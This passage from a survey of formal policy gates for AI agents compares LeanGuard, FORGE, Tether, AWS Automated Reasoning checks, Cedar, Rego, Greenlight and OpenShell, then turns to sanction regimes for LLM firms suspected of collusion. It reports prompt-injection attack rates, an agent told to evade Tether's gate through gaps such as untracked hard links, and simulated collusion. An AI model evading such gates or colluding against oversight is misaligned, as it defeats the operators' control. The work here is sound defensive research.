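The last condition covers missing facts. NOMOS lets a call past a prohibition when the relevant fact is missing. LeanGuard distinguishes a false condition from one it couldn't evaluate, and blocks the call if it couldn't evaluate the condition. LeanGuard also reads the database itself, so it doesn't depend on the agent having looked up the reservation. The gates by Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, let a call through if the gate's own code crashes.

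The proof is about the program that evaluates the rules. Sankar and colleagues defined what the policy language means separately, in temporal logic. They then proved that every call the program allows satisfies that definition, for every policy and every history. Lean checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so the check adds no time to individual calls.

The proof assumes that the written policy was translated correctly, that the database connection supplies correct facts, and that every relevant call passes through the gate. It does not cover the step of turning a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. In the experiments, a language model did this step and sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's limit on the payment.

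Tether's proofs instead concern whether a policy rules out certain outcomes. For a policy of 24 rules, Lean checked seven statements about every possible sequence of allowed actions, for example that data marked secret never reaches an outside host. This helps policy authors because stating such a goal is easier than seeing whether 24 rules together achieve it. But the proofs cover only abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", not the translation of real system calls into those actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that translation with generated workflows and with an agent told to get around the gate. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the team fixed gaps such as untracked hard links, which give one file a second name.

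Sankar and colleagues ran LeanGuard with five open Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks each. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. There may have been more, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the gate, the agents executed none, because by design it lets only allowed calls run. As a more independent measure, a language model judged each run against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without the gate and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned rules outside the formal policy, such as when to hand a customer to a human.

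The effect on attacks was much larger. DTap is a benchmark of attempts to make agents do harm, either through the request itself (direct attacks) or through text the agent reads (indirect attacks). LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. In this set-up the gate could let agents read the customer's records but could not allow any write, so it stopped legitimate bookings and trades as well as harmful ones. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether such a gate can tell the two apart. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely need a write, agents completed 75% of them with or without the gate, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

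In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A gate on tool calls does not check replies.

### FORGE and the customer-service policies

FORGE's Datalog rules derive Allow or Deny for each proposed action. A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules derive neither, the operator's default applies. With 32 agents working at once, the typical check took less than a millisecond.

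Its version of the basic economy rule avoids the mistake that made the NOMOS rule block cabin upgrades. Simplified, it reads:

```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "update_reservation_flights"),
           HasCabin(a, "basic_economy"),
           FlightsBeingChanged(a).
```

The last condition checks whether the call would change the flights, so Rossi could upgrade his cabin without changing the rest of his booking. The airline's confirmation rule is looser. It accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, whichever reservation it was about, so a customer who agrees to an extra bag could unknowingly satisfy the rule for a cancellation. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact call and lets the agent use it only once.

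FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. Palumbo and colleagues argue for this from the gate's design and don't offer a machine-checked proof like LeanGuard's. As with LeanGuard, the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in translation. Palumbo and colleagues also warn that if one function starts several tasks at once, the gate may check an action before the graph contains all the events the action depends on.

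A test with several agents shows why the graph is useful. In a system that assesses the side effects of drugs, one agent retrieves labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Each time another agent gives it a job, the policy requires it to get new approval before retrieving labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs. With FORGE, they again attempted 40, but the gate blocked every one, and the agents got approval before retrying. All 15 runs still ended with the correct answer, though the extra steps raised the cost by about 20%.

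### After a refusal

In the LeanGuard experiments, some agents learned only that a blocked call hadn't run, while others also received the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Agents given this explanation immediately repeated the same forbidden call 22% of the time, compared with 30% for those without it. They later met the missing requirement and completed the action 48 times, compared with 34 times without the explanation. Those 48 completions were only 9% of the refused actions, although many of the refused actions had no permissible version. Overall task success was 70.9% with explanations and 68.9% without, a difference within the margin of error.

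A program can sometimes find the correction to a refused call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals that were due to a wrong argument and used Lean to search for a nearby call that the policy allows. The search succeeded in 88 cases, typically in 2 milliseconds, and produced a proof each time that the policy allows the new call. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the experiments, so the study didn't test how agents would use the suggestions.

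FORGE's refusals can also improve the agent's work. In one demonstration, a coding assistant may not publish code until a security scanner has passed every edit, and a scan doesn't count for edits made after it. The assistant wrote a search function with a serious security hole and tried to publish it. The gate refused and named the missing scan. The assistant ran the scanner, which found the hole, then rewrote the function and published the corrected code.

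In another demonstration, the agents that make up an assistant for one person, Alex, message each other through a tool, so the gate checks those messages too. When a manager's agent asked when Alex was free, the first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed pitch, and a rule against giving reasons blocked it. For the second attempt, the model was given only the rejected answer and the objection, without the private notes behind the answer, so it could remove details but had no source for new ones. The final answer listed only times. This rule relies on a language model to recognize reasons, and the model can miss one.

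Telling the agent why an action was blocked doesn't always help. Reddy and colleagues describe an airline task in which the same gate kept blocking the agent, and the agent failed all five attempts.

### When a gate helps with the task

On the airline tasks, a gate often makes an agent more useful as well as safer, because the booking tools accept forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures by GPT-4o-mini left the database wrong without any error message. An improper cancellation makes the task fail, so blocking it gives the agent another chance.

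Four hand-written gates check whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, check baggage charges, keep the number of passengers fixed, and make the agent read a record before changing it. With these gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it would solve five times out of five from 8% to 26%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the table adds results for newer ones. The studies used different simulated customers and settings, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows.

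| Tasks | Gate | Agent | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | four hand-written gates | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline | four hand-written gates | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Airline | FORGE | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline | FORGE | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Airline | FORGE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Airline | LeanGuard with reasons | five Qwen models | 68.8% | 71.2% |
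| Shop | FORGE | GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Shop | LeanGuard with reasons | five Qwen models | 73.9% | 66.0% |

The gain seems to depend on how often the agent attempts something forbidden. FORGE refused at least one call in 19 of the 50 airline tasks for GPT-5.2 but in only two for Gemini, which gained nothing. Across the three models, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on the tasks where FORGE intervened and stayed at 84.8% on the rest. Yu and colleagues saw no loss on airline tasks where the NOMOS gate never blocked a call. A model that follows the policy more reliably should therefore gain less. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so how much those models would gain is unknown. Selecting tasks can also exaggerate the effect. On eight tasks chosen for their violations, the gain from the four hand-written gates was 30 points instead of 12.

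In the shop, the tools already reject many forbidden calls, so a gate has fewer left to catch and can still lower the success rate. When Reddy and colleagues added gates there, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a programming error blocked calls that the agent had already corrected. LeanGuard reduced success more. This may be partly because one of its shop rules, which was stricter than the shop's own policy, stopped 158 calls.

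Reddy and colleagues also compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. The researchers credit nearly all the gain to the cancellation gate, though removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only two points. Removing any one of the others raised success. The cancellation gate helps most clearly when customers lie. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate, which reads the database, handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without it did so in at most one.

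Norms about the origin of data hinder agents more. Palumbo and colleagues compared two such policies on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces with planted instructions, using a GPT-4o agent that also saw the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results. One policy forbids any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target comes from the user or another trusted source.

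| Policy | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Origin of each action and its target | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential call after untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the finer policy, which let through hardly more attacks, but it still completed a quarter fewer tasks than it could without the policy.

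Tether did better on programming tasks, where it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's automatic monitor, a language model that reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, the monitor caught 89.2% and wrongly stopped 3.5%. Tether's figures probably overstate its performance, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks and counted only runs whose effects Tether can trace. Seventeen of Tether's false alarms came from commands such as a text search through every folder, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. Tether also can't stop an agent from writing malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, because that breaks no rule about where data may go.

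## Policy engines and automated-reasoning checks in commercial products

The gates described so far check an agent's tool calls but not its replies. Companies sell products for both, usually as separate services. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she is entitled to a refund. One kind of product checks this statement against the refund policy. If an agent then tries to pay the refund, another kind checks the tool call. The two checks work differently because a statement is free text that must be translated into logic every time, while a tool call already has a name and fields.

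Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells both policy engines and automated-reasoning checks. Its product for checking statements is Automated Reasoning checks, part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications built on language models. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explains how the product works and reports its test results.

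### From a policy document to a policy model

The service first translates the customer's policy document into a policy model, which consists of typed variables with English descriptions and rules over those variables, written in a standard input language for SMT solvers. A program splits the document into pieces, and a language model writes variables and rules for each piece. If a declaration is malformed, the language model gets the error message and tries again. The program then merges each group of variables with similar descriptions into one variable, so that rules from different pieces can interact. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which is a lot for a person to review.

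The review, which An and colleagues call vetting, is optional. The service warns about unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules in logical notation or in English generated from fixed templates, so a language model cannot distort them. They can also write test questions with answers and expected verdicts. A wrong verdict may come from an error in the policy model or in the translation of the test into logic. The solver can also generate test cases from the rules. These need no translation, so a wrong verdict on one means a rule is wrong.

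An and colleagues vetted the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, which took several person-hours. Near the beginning, the policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Further on it lists exceptions, such as denied boarding. The language model had turned both passages into rules without exceptions:

```
flight operated and passenger did not travel  =>  no refund
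passenger was denied boarding                 =>  refund
```

A passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated meets the conditions of both rules, so the rules contradict each other. The service therefore rejected a correct answer about denied boarding, but it also returned the two rules, so the reviewer could see what to repair.

Some problems were in the policy itself. It offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify, which only the airline can settle. In a guide for startups, AWS claims that teams can go from a compliance document to checking answers in production in 30 minutes, which leaves little time to resolve such questions.

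### The visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the check with a park's admission policy. Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, and any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting price with credits, which come in packs of five. Each credit costs 60 cents and covers a dollar of the price, but anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. Visitors pay 10% tax on what they spend.

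A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot tells her that this is not enough. Whether that's true depends on the credits:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $9.00 for credits + $23.13 in cash |
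| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Buying credits reduces her discount but still saves her 41 cents, which is enough to get her in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two 2025 models, both accepted the chatbot's "no" as valid.

The service has language models translate the exchange into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. P is that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that she has $35.40, and C is that she can't enter. The solver then looks for a situation in which the park's rules and P are true but C is false. It finds one with 15 credits, so C doesn't follow. It also finds a situation without credits in which all three are true, so C doesn't contradict the rules either. The service returns both situations, so a reader can see that the credits make the difference.

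A wrong translation would make all this worthless, so three models translate the exchange independently and the solver compares the results. For each pair of P and C, it counts the translations T that satisfy two conditions:

`T entails (P ⇒ C), and T does not entail ¬P`

The first condition matches translations that mean the same in different words. The second excludes translations that contradict P, since these would entail "if P, then C" for any C. The confidence in a pair is the share of the three translations that meet both conditions. If two models write that the visitor can't enter and one writes that she can, the service gives the first claim a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, it keeps only claims that all three translations support.

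Each claim ends in one of seven findings, which the service tests in this order:

| Finding | When it applies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | the text or its translation is too long | – |
| TranslationAmbiguous | too few translations agree | two translations and a situation in which they differ |
| NoTranslations | the policy model has no variables for the text | the untranslated text |
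| Impossible | the premises contradict the rules | the rules responsible |
| Invalid | the rules and premises imply that the conclusion is false | the rules responsible |
| Valid | the rules and premises imply the conclusion | the rules responsible |
| Satisfiable | the conclusion may be true or false | one situation of each kind |

The chatbot's "no" is Satisfiable. The order of the tests matters because premises that contradict the rules imply every conclusion and its opposite. Without the test for Impossible, any claim about the passenger who was denied boarding would come out as Invalid, including both that she gets a refund and that she doesn't.

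Only a Valid result counts as an approval, and it assumes that the premises taken from the conversation are true. If a 40-year-old visitor claims to be 70, an answer that promises her the senior discount is still Valid. The service checks only whether the price follows from the age she gives, so the park has to check her age.

### What the 99% counts

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, 377 of which had correct answers. They made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. Nobody had vetted the policy models. Each method judged every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions per method.

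In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that a method approved, and recall is the share of correct answers that it approved. Soundness is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals.

| Method | Soundness | False-positive rate | Recall | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 |
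| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the only judge | 97.9% | 6.3% | 35.4% | 35 of 435 |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 |

Soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. One that approved everything would score 67% on this test, since two thirds of the answers were correct. LINC, an academic system, scored 99.9% by approving only 76 answers, and it failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases. An and colleagues acknowledge that their soundness measure rewards abstention, and they report recall for that reason. They chose the measure because a company that runs a chatbot wants to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval.

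A passenger who receives an approved answer cares instead about how often approved answers are wrong. For Amazon's service the rate was 5.6%, compared with 8.0% for the single judge and 7.3% for the judge with extended thinking. The gain is modest, given that the service approved only about one correct answer in seven. With only one translation, its approvals were wrong 7.8% of the time, no better than those of the three judges. So the solver alone seems to have added little on this test, and the gain seems to have come from rejecting claims on which the translations disagreed. The numbers are small, though, and a stronger model would probably improve both the judge and the translations.

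AWS announced "up to 99% verification accuracy", but that figure matches the service's soundness in An and colleagues' test. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that are right, was 42.4%, because the service withheld approval from 962 correct answers. The single judge's accuracy was 54.6%.

An and colleagues reply that a withheld approval isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to a person. That can be a sensible trade-off in regulated industries such as finance. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so revising an answer several times would be slow in a live conversation.

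On 62 test items about Ryanair's policy, vetting raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The team had used some of the items while vetting and held out only about a third, so the improvement partly reflects repairs to known failures.

Revision also raised the share of Valid answers. On policies from six businesses, it went from 9% to 46% after a language model revised rejected answers up to three times using the service's feedback. But these are the service's own verdicts, and an answer revised until it passes a check may pass only because the check has a gap. When An and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions of rejected answers on the original benchmark, a panel of three language-model judges considered about 10% of all final answers wrongly approved. The judges also make mistakes, and they were far more lenient when they supplied the feedback themselves.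 The documents can't answer 14 of the benchmark's questions. After revisions, Amazon's service had approved an answer to one of these, the panel to nine, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to all 14.

### A Cedar policy for the airline

A program that checks actions receives a structured request, so it doesn't need to translate conversations. Many companies already check requests from people and software this way, with policy-as-code. They write the rules in files separate from the application, and programmers can review, test and version the rules like any other code.

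AWS made its policy language Cedar open source in May 2023. An application asks Cedar whether a request is authorized, and Cedar answers "allow" or "deny". A request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context with further details. For the airline's agent, the rule on basic economy could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal is Agent,
    action == Action::"update_reservation_flights",
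    resource is Reservation
);

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"update_reservation_flights",
    resource
) when {
    resource.cabin == "basic_economy" && context.flightsChange
};
```

Cedar denies every request that no permit covers, and a forbid overrides every permit. The `permit` lets the agent use the tool, and the `forbid` blocks flight changes on basic economy reservations. A cabin upgrade doesn't change the flights, so it is allowed. Because a forbid always overrides a permit, Cedar needs no superiority relation, but a policy author can't make an exception to a prohibition by adding a permission. To add the invented exception for flights that the airline cancelled, the author would have to edit the `forbid`.

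Cedar doesn't look anything up, so the airline's own code has to supply the cabin and work out whether the flights would change. If the cabin is missing, Cedar can't evaluate the `forbid` and skips it, so the `permit` lets the change through. As with prohibitions in NOMOS, the policy author can fix this by dropping the `forbid` and letting the `permit` apply only if the flights stay the same or the cabin is known not to be basic economy.

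According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), the company proves safety and correctness properties of a formal model of the Cedar engine. It relies on testing to check that the Rust program customers run behaves like the model.

Policy authors can also analyse their policies. As AWS explains on its open-source blog, a compiler turns a policy into a formula that describes every request the policy allows, and an SMT solver answers questions about the formula. The airline could ask whether its policy allows any request to change the flights of a basic economy reservation. The answer would cover all possible requests, including ones nobody thought to test. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues list this kind of analysis in *Cedar* among the aims of the language's design, along with speed and safety.

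Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the airline's confirmation rule is awkward to enforce. Another program has to track the conversation and add "customer confirmed" to the context, and Cedar does not check that this is true. AWS has released another open-source language, Dogwood, for rules about sequences. It uses temporal logic much as LeanGuard does.

### Open Policy Agent and Rego

Open Policy Agent is an older open-source engine that many companies use for servers, cloud infrastructure and access to data. Its language, Rego, grew out of Datalog. An application sends the engine structured data and gets back a decision. The same norm in Rego:

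```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "update_reservation_flights"
    not forbidden_change
}

forbidden_change if {
    input.reservation.cabin == "basic_economy"
    input.flights_change
}
```

The first line denies any call that no rule allows. But the policy has the same weakness as the first Cedar version. If the input lacks the cabin, Rego can't derive `forbidden_change`, treats its negation as true, and allows the call. The default denial doesn't help because the second rule overrides it.

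Rego is more flexible than Cedar. A Rego policy can search through nested lists, combine several data sources and return a detailed answer, such as a list of every broken rule, whereas Cedar returns "allow" or "deny". An airline could put more of its policy into Rego, including some of the record-keeping that Cedar leaves to the application. This flexibility makes it harder to prove general properties of a policy, so policy authors rely mostly on tests. Policies that language models write in Rego also match the expected decisions less often than those they write in Cedar.

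Open Policy Agent only returns a decision, so the application has to request one before every relevant action and enforce it. If an airline's application omits that request for one of its six tools that change the database, the policy does not restrict that tool.

### Amazon's gateway and AWS Greenlight

AgentCore Policy, which AWS announced in December 2025, supplies this missing part for agents. According to AWS, the service intercepts all traffic through an AgentCore gateway, the point through which agents connect to their tools, and evaluates each request with Cedar before the tool runs. AWS promises "real-time, deterministic controls" that operate outside the agent's code (*Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). If the claim holds, a call that the policy denies won't run, whatever the model has concluded or an attacker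 has persuaded it to do. The customer still has to route every tool through the gateway, write the right policy and supply correct facts.

AWS Greenlight, released as a preview on December 1, 2026, is supposed to help teams write the policy. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. A language model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources the agent isn't supposed to reach. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked, much as Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations to test NOMOS. Greenlight then installs the approved policies at an AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. It denies access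 to every tool and network destination the team hasn't approved.

In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that Greenlight extends AgentCore Policy by checking rules before they take effect. A solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. The service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

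Such a search might examine Rossi's upgrade to economy followed by a change of flights. If the airline wrote the rule that no reservation that began as basic economy may end up with different flights, the search should find the upgrade as a way around it. If the airline wrote only the rule on the current cabin, the search would find nothing wrong, because the sequence breaks no rule. The solver can't determine which rule the airline meant.

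AWS describes automated reasoning as proving or disproving statements with 100% certainty and tells customers that they need to test each rule only once (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). A proof does cover cases that no tester would think of. But Dickson points out that it can show only that the rules are consistent, and consistent rules can still be wrong. Most companies keep part of their policy in folders, in the memories of long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions.

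Dickson also reports the assumptions listed in AWS's documentation, and gives AWS some credit for candour. The analysis assumes that tools report correctly, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Greenlight can't determine who is a manager unless a rule or a call contains that information. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, a problem Google's Sapien had with "London Luxury Hotel" and "London Luxury". Some checks end without a result. The permission analysis covers the gateway that the customer names, but doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a tool through a different one. LeanGuard and FORGE depend on largely the same assumptions.

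Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, would ask AWS what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight blocks unapproved tools by default, but if an agent uses an approved tool in an unforeseen way, the outcome depends on how broadly the customer wrote the permission. Bellamkonda also notes that a refund limit is easy to enforce, whereas a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

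AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for Greenlight by calculating that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps succeeds in only about 35% of tasks with 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if errors are independent and each one ruins the task. A gate can stop only errors that break a rule, and an agent that books a passenger on the right flight on the wrong day may not break any. So Greenlight could reduce harmful actions without bringing the success rate near 100%.

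Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies, and LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants a record of why each decision was made. These are plans for a preview, so they are not yet evidence that Greenlight works. Dickson advises customers to run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, to name a person responsible for each rule, and to keep people involved in any action that can't be undone.

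### OpenShell and changes in permission

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source program, works at a lower level. It runs each agent in its own sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, a policy file controls which files the agent may open, what requests it may make to the operating system, and which network addresses and credentials it may use. The agent never sees the real credentials, and OpenShell logs every decision to allow or deny. It runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

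In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit under the Linux Foundation, and had begun to adopt Cedar for OpenShell's sandbox policies. The organizations that build on OpenShell will govern it at the foundation, according to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026). The policies had previously been written in YAML, a general format for configuration files. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for the change: Cedar is an open standard, it offers a path to rules about sequences of actions, and comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether one allows more than the other.

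Comparing policies matters because agents that work for hours keep needing new permissions, as when a coding agent asks for access to one more website. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that reviewing permissions by hand becomes unworkable at the scale on which agents operate. A solver can instead search for a request that the new policy would allow but an approved outer limit would not. If there is none, the change stays within what a person has already accepted, and nobody has to read it. Otherwise, the solver returns the request as an example, which is easier to judge than a page of rules. Acar and Goldweber use the same kind of comparison to order candidate translations by strictness.

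Raman lists both the prover for Cedar policies and the rules about sequences as still to come. For now, OpenShell provides isolation and logging, and customers have to write their own policy. The airline's rule about basic economy also fits poorly at this level, because the sandbox controls files and connections, while a fare class is a detail inside a request to the booking system. An airline that ran its agent in OpenShell would still need a gate at the booking tool to stop Rossi's change.

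## Institutions specified for groups of language-model agents

A gate checks what one agent proposes, but a group of agents can do harm without any of them proposing a forbidden action. Suppose two airlines fly the same two routes, and each uses an agent to decide how many seats to offer. If each agent gradually withdraws from a different route, passengers on both routes lose the benefits of competition, although offering fewer seats breaks no rule. A norm against this has to refer to what the agents do together over time. Researchers on multi-agent systems write such norms as part of an institution, which also specifies who takes part, which actions count as moves, what consequences those moves have and how the rules can change.

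### What an institution adds to a list of norms

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes a small institution for agents that share one resource. The institution has three roles. Subjects ask for exclusive access, the chair grants, extends or revokes it, and only the server handles the resource itself. The specification also records whether the resource is free, who holds it and which requests are waiting.

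For each move, Artikis distinguishes whether an agent can physically make it, is permitted to make it, and has the institutional power to make it, meaning that the move would count. A subject can send a second request while its first is pending, and nobody sanctions the subject because the request is permitted. But the subject lacks the power to make a second request, so the chair ignores the message. Similarly, any of an airline's agents could write "refund approved", but the institution might count only the supervisor's message as an approval. A plain list of obligations, prohibitions and permissions can't express this difference.

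Agents that do something forbidden or neglect an obligation face sanctions. Agents can also change the rules while the system is running. To do this, they start a second procedure, such as the vote in Artikis's example, to decide on changes to the rules of the first. They can start a third to decide on changes to the rules of the second. The specification defines which agents have the power to propose a change. Artikis treats possible sets of rules as points with distances between them. He evaluates each proposal by distance and by its effect on the system's overall utility, and restricts the adoption of proposals that do badly.

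Proposals for language-model agents draw on older tools for building institutions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. Designers use ISLANDER, a graphical editor, to define roles, rules and interaction protocols. AMELI runs the finished institution, mediating between the agents and applying sanctions. MOISE+ describes an organisation by its hierarchy of roles, the division of its goals into subgoals, and the norms that link roles to goals.

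AMELI does not need access to the agents' internals, so in principle an institution's guarantees hold regardless of which agents take part. But according to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), researchers in this tradition built that independence into the architecture and, if they verified it at all, did so formally. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models respond to sanctions as a designer expects.

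### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues propose governing groups of agents with a governance graph. Its nodes are the standings an agent can have, and its arrows are the legal moves between them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, built one for two firms in a simulated market. A firm in good standing is Active but can fall to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended, and it can recover from each of these states.

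A public file, the manifest, specifies the whole institution, with its states, transitions, fines and conditions for recovery. Three programs apply it. The Oracle, ordinary code without a language model, looks for signs of collusion in public market data and opens a case when it finds them. A policy program, itself part of the manifest, uses the case and the firm's current state to request a transition. The Controller carries out the request only if the manifest contains that transition, the firm is in the right state and any waiting period is over. It records both completed and blocked transitions in a log that cannot be changed later. Each entry identifies the case, the transition and the exact version of the manifest.

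The norms follow a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom developed in 1995 for human institutions. The central norm of the market reads:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | any firm in the market |
| Modality | obligated |
| Aim | choose independently |
| Object | the quantities the firm produces |
| Condition | the Oracle detects evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | Active → Warning |

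Pierucci and colleagues argue that a norm stated only in a prompt has no penalty for agents that ignore it, so compliance depends on the agents' dispositions. Their graph is meant to work even if the agents care only about profit.

The table also shows a weakness. The firm's duty is to choose independently, but nobody can observe independence, so the penalty depends on a pattern in the data. A firm that specialises in a product because it makes that product cheaply could receive a warning without having coordinated with anyone. Following the manifest exactly doesn't close this grounding gap.

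The institution mostly relies on sanctioning. It doesn't alter the quantities that an agent chooses, except that a suspended firm produces nothing. Pierucci and colleagues' general version allows more regimentation, since each state can include a list of the actions still available to the agent.

They also discuss how many states a graph should have. With only two states, Active and Suspended, a designer sets about three parameters, but a small anomaly then leads to the same penalty as a cartel, and an aggressive agent may tolerate occasional suspensions. Four states allow graduated responses but need at least 18 parameters.

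### One suspected case

Suppose Firm 2 produces almost only product B and leaves product A to Firm 1. The Oracle checks for four patterns: firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time, firms' quantities staying close together for many rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. The last two apply here, so the Oracle opens a case of probable violation, with the market data as evidence. Firm 2 is Active, so the policy program requests the move to Warning, and the Controller makes it.

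Before the next round, the system adds a notice to the prompt of the model that runs Firm 2. In one recorded run, the round 5 notice listed the firm as under review until round 11, with penalties to follow if the problem persisted. It included advice to diversify and a promise of relief after one more clean round. The firm could also see that its rival was under review.

If Firm 2 changes course, the warning expires and the firm is Active again. If it doesn't, another case moves it to Fined, and it loses 35% of the round's profit or $200, whichever is more. The rate rises to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. Fines don't always bring a firm back into compliance. In another run, a firm driven by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028.20 by round 25 and still hadn't had one clean round.

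A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can use it to lower its fine by one level. It cannot do so while the market is too concentrated, meaning that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, is above 0.65. With two firms, the index ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly, and 0.65 corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23.

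The last step, suspension, shuts the firm out of the market for a fixed time, such as five rounds. This is an odd remedy with only two firms, since it leaves the rival with a monopoly on both products. The Controller granted only 12 suspensions and refused 244 requests because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for long enough.

### The Cournot experiment

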